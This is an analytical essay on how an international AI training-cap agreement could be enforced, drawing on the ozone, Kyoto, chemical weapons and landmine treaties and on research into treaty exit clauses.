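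False accusations would be a greater danger than in the Iran deal, which mainly concerned one country's conduct. The members of an AI agreement would also be commercial rivals, and four of them might welcome an excuse to hold back a competitor. Regular renewal votes would invite abuse even without an accusation, because members could demand favours in return for their support. A safer version would renew access automatically and use the reversed vote only after inspectors had reported a specified event, such as a refusal to let them into a data centre. A tribunal could then restore deliveries quickly if the report proved wrong. But a defector would try to delay the report, so drafters would need to set a deadline for it and make obstruction a reportable event.

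Resolution 2231 protected business done under existing contracts from retroactive penalties, which made it safer for companies to trade with Iran. The same protection for chip contracts would create a loophole, because a government that planned to cheat could order several years' supply in advance. Compensating suppliers for cancelled orders would be better.

The agreement should also say when a member loses the right to complain. A fixed list of members, like the one the United States relied on in 2020, would let a state that had left use the mechanism against those that stayed. If the agreement instead barred every violator from complaining, the accused could try to block any complaint by accusing the complainant of a violation. In 2025 Russia called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal. A clear date would be easier to apply than a judgement about conduct. A member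 could lose the right to complain on the day it gave notice of withdrawal, publicly stopped observing the cap or had its own rights suspended.

That rule would not help if the main chip supplier broke the agreement by stopping deliveries without cause, much as the United States withdrew its sanctions relief in 2018. The other members would need something besides chips to withhold from it.

Some members might also ignore the result of a vote. This would be less of a problem for a chip programme, which would only have to stop shipping, than for UN sanctions, which depend on many governments restraining their own traders. But a member with its own chip industry could still supply the defector privately. The agreement should prohibit this and name an official whose written notice settles whether access has lapsed. It should also give the monitoring body permanent staff and funding, so that a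 defector's allies could not disable it by refusing to appoint anyone.

Reversing the default could also help with inspections under the MIRI draft, which requires both Council members, the United States and China, to agree before a challenge inspection can take place. If inspections went ahead unless both members voted to stop them, neither could veto one on its own. The accused government could still turn the inspectors away, but it would then be openly refusing an inspection that the agreement required.

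## Treaties that suspend rights but keep duties: ozone, climate and chemical weapons

Governments designed the snapback for one country and could use it only once, but some older treaties have standing procedures that apply to any party. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the Chemical Weapons Convention, a defector can lose particular rights while its duties continue. An AI agreement would need roughly the same arrangement. How well these procedures worked depended a good deal on what the defector stood to lose.

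### The ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed on a schedule for cutting the production and use of CFCs and similar chemicals, and they later agreed to phase them out completely.

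The negotiators had the same difficulty as the twelve states in the opening example. An intact ozone layer protects every country, including those that keep making CFCs, so the parties could not withhold that protection from anyone. They therefore used trade as a benefit they could withhold. Article 4 barred parties from importing the main controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and from exporting the chemicals to them starting in 1993. It also provided for a ban on importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

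A country that stayed outside the treaty would lose suppliers and customers. A company also could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-party and shipping the CFCs home. The ban hurt outsiders more as membership grew, because it left them fewer countries to trade with. The treaty could take effect only after states accounting for two thirds of world consumption had joined, so outsiders were shut out of a large market from the start.

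The parties to the Montreal Protocol did not ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, because they concluded in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible. An AI agreement would have the same problem with products that a banned model had helped to design, because a drug or a piece of software carries no reliable trace of the model that helped design it.

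Article 4 also has an exception that lets parties trade with a non-party if their annual meeting finds that it fully observes the limits and reports its data. A state's conduct therefore matters more than its membership. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, followed the limits anyway, partly to protect its exports.

By 2009 every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade ban is part of the reason, especially for countries such as South Korea, an exporter of electronics and appliances that joined in 1992. But chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for that money, so it is hard to say how many countries the ban would have brought in without the fund.

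### Outcasting

The American legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro named this kind of enforcement in their 2011 article *Outcasting*. The term means denying lawbreakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. *Outcasting* responds to the old objection that international law is not really law because no police force makes states obey it, and argues that legal systems have often managed without police. Medieval Iceland had courts but no officials to carry out judgments, so ordinary people enforced them by refusing outlaws food, shelter and help. The medieval church could excommunicate people. In much of international law, Hathaway and Shapiro argue, a treaty sets the rules and the other states enforce them by withholding benefits from any state that breaks them.

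The lawyer Wolfgang Friedmann had made a similar point in a 1969 lecture, which Buscemi cites. He thought the essential sanction among cooperating states was the loss of "the privilege of membership and participation".

Hathaway and Shapiro use the Montreal Protocol as an example, and it fits their idea well. Parties to the ozone treaty, like parties to a training cap, cannot sensibly answer a breach in kind, because making more CFCs would damage the ozone layer they share. They can withhold trade instead, and each government can do this through its own customs officers, without using force.

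Outcasting works only on a state that wants what it would lose and cannot get it elsewhere. It also takes time, and a state might finish a training run before the loss of trade began to hurt it.

### How the ozone parties treated Russia

The trade ban applies to countries outside the treaty. The treaty has a separate procedure for parties that miss their targets, which the parties adopted in 1992 and amended in 1998. A party can report itself or another party, and the secretariat can also raise a case. An Implementation Committee of ten parties from different regions examines the case and makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides. A party involved in a case cannot help draft or adopt the committee's recommendations, even if it sits on the committee.

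The parties have agreed that they can respond by offering help with data, technology, training and money, by issuing a caution, or by suspending specific rights under the treaty, such as those concerning trade, production, technology transfer or funding. Their list of responses does not include expulsion. The suspension item cites the general law on suspending treaties, so a defector could argue that the other parties must first meet the conditions of Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, including unanimity. In practice the parties have relied mostly on aid and cautions. The cautions commonly warn that exporting countries may stop supplying the chemicals to the cautioned country if it falls further behind.

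Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the January 1, 1996 deadline for developed countries to stop making and using CFCs. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined the statement. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and Russian factories had no money to convert. Russia asked for more time and financial help.

The other parties refused to change the deadline. In December 1995 they supported international funding for Russia on condition that it supplied better data and a detailed plan, and they limited its exports. Russia could keep selling the chemicals to certain former Soviet neighbours that depended on them, but those countries were not to resell them elsewhere. The parties normally decide by consensus, but they adopted this decision even though Russia objected to the export limits.

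Russia could not draw on the treaty's own fund, which serves developing countries. Russia's money came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, and from donor governments working through the World Bank. In 1998 the donors agreed to pay Russia's seven producers about $26 million to close their CFC plants. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

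The money probably contributed most to ending the breach, since lack of money was its main cause. It also gave the other parties leverage, because they could hold back later payments if Russia stopped reporting. The export limits were meant more to keep Russia's delay from undermining the phase-out elsewhere than to punish it, but smugglers still got a good deal of Russian CFC into Western Europe and the United States. Suspending Russia's rights would not have paid for any plant closures, although one could object that the money rewarded Russia for being late.

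Russia announced its breach in advance and gained little from it except time. Aid is much less likely to stop a government that wants a model and is training it in secret.

The ozone treaty has had secret breaches too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production of it. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, emissions fell, and China lost no rights. This was easier because the government had little reason to protect the companies responsible. Researchers could also detect the breach without China's permission by sampling air in other countries, a method that would not work for AI training runs.

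### Kyoto's suspensions for bad accounting

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited most developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Each country received one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it could emit under its limit. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell its surplus allowances, and one that emitted more could buy them. Access to this market, much like trade in CFCs, was a benefit that could be withheld from a country.

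A body called the enforcement branch decided whether a country had broken the rules. Its ten members served as individuals, not as government representatives, so the accused government had no vote. A decision needed the support of three quarters of the members, including majorities of both those from countries with emission limits and those from countries without, so neither group could rule against a country alone.

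The penalty depended on the breach. A country that could not account properly for its emissions or allowances lost access to the market. A country that exceeded its limit lost the right to sell allowances and had to submit a plan for returning to compliance. It also had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every tonne over the limit.

If a country may emit 100 million tonnes but emits 110 million without buying allowances for the difference, it would lose 13 million tonnes from its next limit. A limit that would otherwise be 100 million tonnes would fall to 87 million. The extra 3 million tonnes, 30% of the excess, work like interest on a loan, at about 5.4% a year over five years.

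Critics such as the economist Scott Barrett saw early on that this penalty was weak. Governments still had to negotiate the limits for the next period, and a country that expected a deduction could hold out for a more generous limit. It could also exceed the next limit and postpone the deduction again, or refuse to accept another limit. The penalty's legal basis was also doubtful, because the Protocol required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, but governments adopted the penalties by an ordinary decision.

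The suspensions for bad accounting were more effective. From 2008 to 2012, the branch suspended Greece, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania from the market. Greece had changed the bodies that compiled its emissions data and could not show that the new arrangement worked. It lost access in April 2008 and regained it that November. Ukraine's suspension lasted about five months, Bulgaria's about seven, and Romania's and Lithuania's a little under a year. Croatia, which disputed how many allowances it should have, was suspended for just over two years.

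Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine had large surpluses of allowances to sell because their industries had shrunk since 1990, so suspension delayed valuable sales. They could end the suspension by hiring staff and improving their records, without closing any power stations. Other governments also had a practical reason to insist on the penalty, since nobody wants to buy allowances from a country that cannot count its own emissions. An AI agreement could have a similar rule for any member whose chip register inspectors cannot verify.

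No country ever incurred the 1.3-for-1 penalty. All the countries that remained bound by their limits met them, nine by buying allowances or credits. Canada, which was far over its limit, withdrew from the treaty.

### Canada's withdrawal

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but from 2008 to 2012 they were almost a fifth above the 1990 level. It would have exceeded its limit for the period by more than 700 million tonnes, and the deduction would have been more than 900 million tonnes, well over a year of Canadian emissions.

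On December 12, 2011, Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. Kent put the cost of staying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly to buy allowances, and argued that the treaty could not work without limits on the two largest emitters, the United States and China. The protocol allowed a party to leave with a year's notice and without giving reasons. The UN received Canada's notice on December 15, so the withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the end of the period in which Canada's emissions would count.

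The enforcement branch could not judge a country's total until experts had reviewed the data for all five years and governments had had extra time, until late 2015, to buy allowances. Canada therefore left about three years before anyone could have found that it had exceeded its limit. It might also have avoided the deduction by remaining a party but accepting no limit for the years after 2012. Japan, Russia and New Zealand did this, so they had no later allowance from which an excess could have been deducted.

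Other governments criticized Canada, but it remained a party to the broader UN climate convention and joined the Paris Agreement in 2016. The withdrawal quite possibly made no difference to Canada's emissions, because a government unwilling to pay 14 billion dollars would probably have missed the limit even if it had stayed.

A penalty that starts in the next period can only affect a state that is still a member and has something left to lose. An AI agreement could instead judge each breach as it occurred and take the penalty from something the member had already handed over, such as a cash deposit. The 1.3-for-1 rule also works only if a country can make up for an extra tonne by emitting less later. A similar rule might suit a yearly budget of permitted compute, but it would not suit a cap meant to prevent dangerous models from existing, because a state cannot make up for training such a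 model by training a smaller one the next year.

### Article XII and the case against Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans developing, producing, possessing and using chemical weapons. It has 193 parties, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. The MIRI draft takes much of its procedure for accusations from this treaty, but not the power to suspend a party's rights.

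*Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces Article XII, which contains this power. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council first asks a party to correct a problem by a set date. If the party fails to do so, the Council may recommend that the Conference, which includes all parties, "restrict or suspend" the party's rights until it acts. Where a prohibited activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may also recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions. It must refer particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Convention does not provide for expulsion.

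Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals that Syria declared and shipped abroad, but the declaration was incomplete. According to *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, Syria carried out more than 300 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018, most of them with chlorine.

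A joint UN-OPCW team identified those responsible for some of the attacks until November 2017, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. The following June, parties to the Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own investigation team, which Russia could not veto. An AI agreement could benefit from a similar second forum, where no member has a veto, if its council deadlocked.

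In its first report, in April 2020, the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, dropping sarin in two of them and chlorine on a hospital in the third. The attacks affected at least 106 people. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind these attacks, declare any weapons it still had and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The vote was 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. The decision needed support from two thirds of all Council members, which is 28, so abstentions had the same effect as votes against, and it passed with one vote to spare.

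Syria took none of the three steps. The Trench points out that Syria had always denied using chemical weapons, so complying would have meant admitting to major lies.

On April 21, 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body or their subsidiary organs. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Abstentions do not count, so the majority was 85%, well above the required two thirds. The 87 states in favor were still fewer than half of the parties. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, no member had received such a penalty before.

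OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) gives the reasons for suspending Syria's rights. Syria had used chemical weapons, which implied that it had kept some it should have declared and destroyed. It had also ignored the 90-day deadline and refused to cooperate with the investigators. The Conference stated that the suspension did not affect Syria's obligations under the Convention.

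Syria's delegate called the allegations fabricated. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that many of the states that voted against the suspension thought the OPCW was becoming politicized and doubted the investigation team's legitimacy. Russia and Syria alleged a Western plot. The regional figures in The Trench weaken that claim, because more states voted for the suspension than against it in every region. But in Africa 16 states abstained and only 11 voted in favour, so many governments evidently preferred to stay out of the dispute.

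The suspension came four years after the attacks and a year after the report on them. The 90-day deadline alone would be far too long for an AI agreement.

### What the suspension changed

Losing its rights did little harm to Bashar al-Assad's government. Syria had only one vote among 193 and had little chance of winning election to the Council while accused of using sarin. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty "largely symbolic", though one that sent a political signal. SIPRI's *Chemical, biological and health security threats*, a chapter in the Stockholm research institute's yearbook, records that Syria supplied some additional information in 2023. Inspectors still had serious concerns about undeclared stocks.

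In November 2023 the Conference recommended that members stop transferring certain chemicals to Syria, along with the equipment and technology for making them. This was its first use of the paragraph on collective measures (OPCW, 2023). The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, according to Newsday. Fewer states supported this than had supported suspending Syria's right to vote, perhaps because they would have to act themselves. Each government was to apply the measures under its own laws, and Western countries already had broad sanctions on Syria. Assad's policy did not noticeably change.

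This changed when rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and in March 2025 inspectors began visiting suspected sites, which may number more than 100. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and interviewed former weapons experts. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June Syria amended its declaration to include facilities and munitions that the old government had hidden.

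Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once it had completed all three measures demanded in 2020. By late May 2026 it had completed none of them. Insisting on this condition would have penalized the new government, which was opening the sites, because the previous one had concealed them. In November 2025 the Conference therefore let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) specifies that this sets no precedent.

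The Council restored Syria's rights on July 9, 2026. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that 67 states sponsored the decision and that the Council adopted it by consensus. Abdulghany, the head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had found with the original declaration remained unresolved. Syria's duties continue, as do the investigations of past attacks. Also on July 9, the Council approved a plan for verifying the destruction of some of the newly declared material. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that inspectors confirmed in August that 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs were gone.

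Other organizations have readmitted states that had not met the conditions for readmission, but the OPCW had better reasons than most, because Syria had a new government whose cooperation inspectors could see. There was still reason for caution, because 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation. The Council could have restored Syria's rights in stages, for example by returning its vote once inspectors had access and its eligibility for office once its declaration was complete. An AI agreement could include such stages so that members would not have to abandon their own conditions after a change of government.

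The suspension did not bring Syria back into compliance, since a civil war removed the government that had refused to comply. But because Syria had remained a party, its duties passed to the new government without negotiation, and the OPCW could send inspectors without first asking Syria to rejoin. Expulsion might have been less damaging than this suggests, because a 2013 Security Council resolution separately required Syria to give up its chemical weapons. A state expelled from an AI agreement would probably not be under such a resolution, especially if it could veto one.

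### Comparing the penalties

| Case | What the state lost | Value to the state | Return to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, ozone | Some export markets; aid depended on progress | Aid mattered more than exports | Almost five years late |
| Six countries, Kyoto | Access to emissions trading | High for those with surpluses | Five months to just over two years |
| Canada, Kyoto | Nothing, because it withdrew first | None | Never met its limit |
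| Syria, chemical weapons | Vote and eligibility for office | Low | Began only after a change of government |

These cases fit outcasting fairly well. States corrected their conduct when they wanted what the others were withholding and could get it back on reasonable terms. But the states with the most to regain also had the easiest problems to fix. Bulgaria needed better records, whereas Assad was fighting for survival and would have had to confess to war crimes. Broad Western sanctions, which hurt Syria far more than losing its vote in The Hague, had not changed his conduct either, so we cannot conclude that a more valuable benefit would have changed Syria's behaviour.

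Like Syria, a great power with a secret AI programme might believe that its survival depended on keeping what it had built, in this case the model. Like Canada, it could leave before any penalty took effect. Smaller members with poorly kept chip registers would be much more like Greece. Drafters could give these cases different procedures. An expert body like Kyoto's enforcement branch could suspend chip deliveries over unreliable records and resume them once inspectors were satisfied, with no political vote on either decision. If the full membership had to vote on every late register, governments would soon be trading favours over bookkeeping, and the council would have less time to deal with hidden training runs.

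## Whether exit clauses weaken or strengthen compliance

Canada escaped the Kyoto Protocol's penalty by giving a year's notice and leaving. Drafters of an AI agreement could try to prevent this by omitting the exit clause. Withdrawal would then be harder to justify, but governments could still attempt it, and some might cheat in secret because they had no lawful way to leave.

### When a treaty has no exit clause

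Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party can leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no terms on leaving or ending it, Article 56 bars a state from withdrawing unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least 12 months' notice.

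Lawyers have long disagreed about which treaties a state may leave when the text has no exit clause. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012), Humphrey Waldock proposed two lists to the International Law Commission in 1963. One covered treaties that a state could leave, such as those founding international organizations, and the other covered treaties that would bind it indefinitely, such as disarmament treaties. An AI agreement that capped training and created an agency to inspect data centres would belong on both lists. The Commission could not agree on them, so the final text of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties refers only to the treaty's nature and the parties' intentions.

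Article 62 also allows a party to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. The International Court of Justice applies these conditions strictly, and it rejected Hungary's attempt to rely on the article in the Danube dams case. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that legal scholars disagree about whether the article is valid and usable in practice.

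Some states have left without a clear right to. Indonesia announced its withdrawal from the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies had similarly left the World Health Organization before that. All of them returned within a few years and accepted that they had only paused their participation. When North Korea tried to leave a UN human rights treaty in 1997, the Secretary-General replied that withdrawal required the consent of every other party. Three years later North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty, apparently accepting that it was still bound.

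Without an exit clause, these states could return more easily because nobody had to readmit them. But their absence had left little to resolve beyond unpaid dues. A state that trained a forbidden model while absent from an AI agreement would still have the model when it returned.

### How a right to leave can weaken an agreement

A government that can leave easily risks little by joining. It might sign an AI agreement to receive chips and learn how the inspectors work, then withdraw once it had what it wanted. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) argues that a state that expects its partners to leave also has less reason to spend money on complying. In an AI agreement, complying might mean closing a laboratory or fitting monitoring equipment to every large cluster. A strict exit clause gives the parties more confidence that the others will stay, and it discourages governments that are not serious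 from joining.

*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a working paper on trade policy, reaches a related conclusion with a formal model. In the model, negotiators do not know what their countries will want later, and the depth of an agreement affects the chance that a country will leave. The possibility of exit makes it best to agree on less at the start, and full cooperation is never the best choice. For example, two governments that feared their successors would leave might settle on a cap of 10^26 FLOP instead of a stricter cap of 10^24.

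An exit clause also gives a cheater a lawful way out. A state that breaks a treaty may have to answer to the treaty's tribunal, and the other parties may suspend their own obligations toward it. A state that withdraws properly avoids both consequences for anything it does after leaving. It remains responsible for earlier breaches, but somebody has to discover them, and inspectors lose their access when the withdrawal takes effect. North Korea had left inspectors' questions unanswered for almost ten years when it invoked the exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

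One departure may also lead to others. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period had lost a member, so the withdrawals must have been concentrated in a few treaties. Many of these withdrawals were probably harmless. Governments leave old labour conventions when they ratify newer versions, and treaties from the late 1940s had lost members far more often than recent ones. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one state's exit from an organization makes further exits more likely. Parties to a training cap would have a particular reason to follow a state that left, because it might be about to build the system they feared.

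### How it can strengthen one

The main argument for exit clauses is that they work like insurance. Few governments would accept a permanent cap on a technology whose benefits and dangers they cannot yet estimate. If they can leave when the agreement turns out badly, more of them will join, and Helfer thinks they may also accept stricter duties. Both this argument and the working paper's model can be right, because a government may promise more with an exit clause than without one, and still promise less than it would if it were sure that nobody would want to leave.

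Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made a similar argument about escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). These are narrower than exit clauses because they let a government set aside an obligation temporarily while it remains a party. Under the world trade rules of the time, a government could protect an industry from a surge of imports if it compensated the countries it harmed or accepted equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner argued that such a clause makes an agreement last longer, provided that a government must give something up to use it.

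Suppose protecting an industry is worth 5 units to a government in an ordinary year and 40 in a crisis, and the future benefits of a trade agreement are worth 30. Without an escape clause, the government breaks the agreement in the first crisis, because 40 is more than 30. If it can pay 12 to set the obligation aside for a year, it does so in a crisis and stays in the agreement. In ordinary years it complies, because 5 is less than 12. If the price were below 5, the government would use the clause every year. If it were above 30, the government would break the agreement instead of paying.

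Temporary relief suits tariffs because a government can lower them again. But a model trained during a year of relief from a cap would still exist after the year ended. An AI agreement could therefore use priced escape clauses for duties that a state can suspend and resume without lasting harm, such as updating a chip register on time, but not for the cap.

An exit clause may also lead a government to announce its departure when it might otherwise have cheated in secret. Helfer asks why any government would leave openly if it could cheat with little risk of detection. One reason is reputation, since a state that follows the procedure and explains itself shows some respect for the rules. The decision also depends on the other consequences of leaving and of cheating.

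Suppose a government is determined to train a forbidden model. It would lose 20 units, in delay and missed chip deliveries, if it left openly, and 100 if it were caught cheating. It will leave openly only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%. If drafters raise the loss from leaving to 60, that chance has to be above 60%. The larger loss may also persuade some governments to give up the model, so strict exit terms can still be worthwhile. But the stricter they are, the better the inspections have to be. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give up its large clusters, which makes leaving about as damaging as it can be, but one of the draft's authors admits that small data centres would be hard to find.

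The last argument for exit clauses is that a threat to leave can force other members to fix a bad agreement. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death to about $8,300. The following spring, airlines agreed to a limit of $75,000 on flights to and from the United States, and Washington withdrew its notice just before it took effect. Helfer's count omits successful threats like this one, so it understates how much governments use exit clauses. Governments also use withdrawal itself as a bargaining tool. The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 over complaints about the organization's politics and returned in 1980.

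This kind of leverage is very unequal. If a small country threatened to leave an AI agreement, the others might barely notice, but if the United States or China did, the other parties might raise the cap to keep it in. That could save the agreement but remove much of the protection it was meant to provide.

### Notice periods and waiting periods

The most widely cited data on exit terms come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which examines a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. About 60% had an exit clause, including nearly all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. The most common notice periods were 12 months and six months. Most of the agreements had only two parties, so one party's withdrawal would end the treaty, as it would in an agreement between the United States and China alone.

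Besides a notice period, some treaties have a waiting period, an initial number of years in which no party may give notice. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) reports that Koremenos found longer notice periods to be more common where parties are tempted to cheat while the others comply, since the notice gives the others time to react. Koremenos also found that longer waiting periods are more common where a government might break its own promise later, when its interests or leaders have changed.

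Under a training cap, each party would like the others to stop while it continues, and each government has to worry about what its successors will do. Koremenos's data suggest that negotiators facing these two problems would want both a long notice period and a waiting period. Her book *The Continent of International Law* argues that such details keep governments from abusing exit and escape clauses.

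The Paris Agreement on climate change barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for its first three years, and a withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim 2024) points out that the withdrawal could take effect only on November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. His successor rejoined after the United States had been out for only 107 days. When Trump returned to office and gave notice again in January 2025, the waiting period had expired, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. A waiting period can thus protect a new agreement through a change of government, but only until the period expires.

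Huikuri and Shim conclude that the clause largely muted the effect of the first withdrawal. It did keep the United States in the agreement, but Trump had said in 2017 that his government would immediately stop carrying out its commitments. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and does not penalize a country that misses it, so staying in required very little of the government. If a government stopped observing a training cap on the day it announced its withdrawal, three more years of membership would be worth much less to the other parties.

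### What researchers have measured

Statistical studies have tested parts of these arguments by measuring whether states join treaties, how strict negotiators make the exit clauses, and what happens to states that leave. None measures whether states comply better with treaties that have exit clauses than with treaties that don't.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) covers 619 environmental agreements, which resemble a training cap because outsiders benefit from the members' restraint. About 36% of the agreements had no notice period, 34% required exactly 12 months' notice, just over a quarter required less, and about 2% required more. The study estimates how likely states were to sign each kind of agreement between 2004 and 2014, allowing for states' tendency to join agreements that others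 have already joined.

Agreements requiring more than 12 months' notice of withdrawal had over ten times the odds of gaining another signatory than those requiring exactly 12 months, while those requiring less had about a sixth of the odds. This supports the idea that states prefer partners who cannot leave suddenly. But only about a dozen of the 619 agreements (2%) had the longer notice periods, and they may have attracted states for other reasons. In the decade before 2004, long notice periods made states less likely to sign. States were also more likely to sign agreements whose notice periods matched those in treaties they had already signed, so some of their preferences may be habit.

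In the same model, agreements that provided for sanctions, or for revoking the treaty after a breach, had about 85% lower odds of gaining a signatory. Peacock and colleagues included this factor only as a control, and agreements with sanctions probably differ from others in many ways. Still, the result suggests that drafters who add strong penalties to an AI agreement may have to offer states something else to get them to join.

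Huikuri and Shim examined 2,536 investment treaties, in which two countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly. For each one, they calculated how many years it would bind a state that gave notice of termination the day after ratification. Some treaties allow termination at any time. Others bind their parties for decades, or renew automatically unless one party gives notice during a short window.

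The study found that capital-exporting democracies get longer commitments from less democratic partners. Huikuri and Shim explain that such a democracy wants to bind a government that might seize its companies' property, but the same terms also bind the democracy, whose own voters may later want new regulations. So it prefers an easier exit when its partner is trustworthy. The pattern did not appear when the exporter was an autocracy.

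This is evidence that governments take exit clauses seriously when they negotiate. It does not show that strict clauses improve compliance, because negotiators chose them for the partners they trusted least. If those partners later broke their promises more often, the clause would look harmful even if it had helped. The United States would probably face the same choice in talks with China. It would want to prevent China from leaving while remaining free to leave itself, but both would have to accept the same clause.

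Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, measured how other states react when a state withdraws from a treaty. The data cover more than 74,000 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, because later departures might have been reactions to the first. For each case, the study compared how often the treaty's remaining members ratified other agreements with the departing state before and after it left, and did the same for states that had never joined the treaty. Any general decline in treaty-making should affect both groups, so the difference between their changes estimates the damage done by the withdrawal.

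In the seven years after a state withdrew from a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it than they would otherwise have done. States outside the treaty showed no similar reaction. The effect was larger for withdrawals that attracted more attention. After withdrawals from security and economic treaties, it also extended to agreements on other subjects. When France left a NATO agreement in 1966, for example, its allies reacted angrily and tried to punish it.

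Leaving therefore has consequences, even when it is lawful, and an exit from an AI agreement would probably be prominent and concern security. But a government that expected a forbidden model to give it a decisive lead would hardly give it up to avoid losing one future agreement in twelve or thirteen. Schmidt also did not compare withdrawal with breach, so we cannot tell from this result whether governments suffer less for leaving openly than for being caught in a breach.

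Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that most organizations survive when a state leaves. This is reassuring for an agreement with enough members to spare one, but under the MIRI draft, the council would have only one member left if either the United States or China withdrew.

### The landmine treaty in wartime

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines and has more than 160 parties, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Its exit clause, Article 20, is stricter than most. A party that wants to leave must fully explain its reasons and give six months' notice. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. This prevents a state from leaving when it most wants to use what the treaty forbids. The 1949 Geneva Conventions contain a similar rule.

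In March 2025, three years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The three Baltic states gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. The withdrawals took effect between December 27, 2025, and February 20, 2026. The governments said they were leaving because Russia had become more dangerous and was not bound by the ban.

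For these five countries, the exit clause worked much as its defenders would hope. They debated withdrawal in their parliaments, announced it and waited out their notice periods, and none appears to have laid mines before its period ended. But none reversed its decision during that time, even though the UN and many other parties urged them to stay.

The five governments coordinated, and their withdrawals came so close together that some may have prompted others. But all five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, so the same threat might have led each of them to leave separately. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. An AI agreement could face a similar wave of withdrawals if a state outside it suddenly made progress, and it would be just as hard to tell how many parties had left because of that state and how many because of one another.

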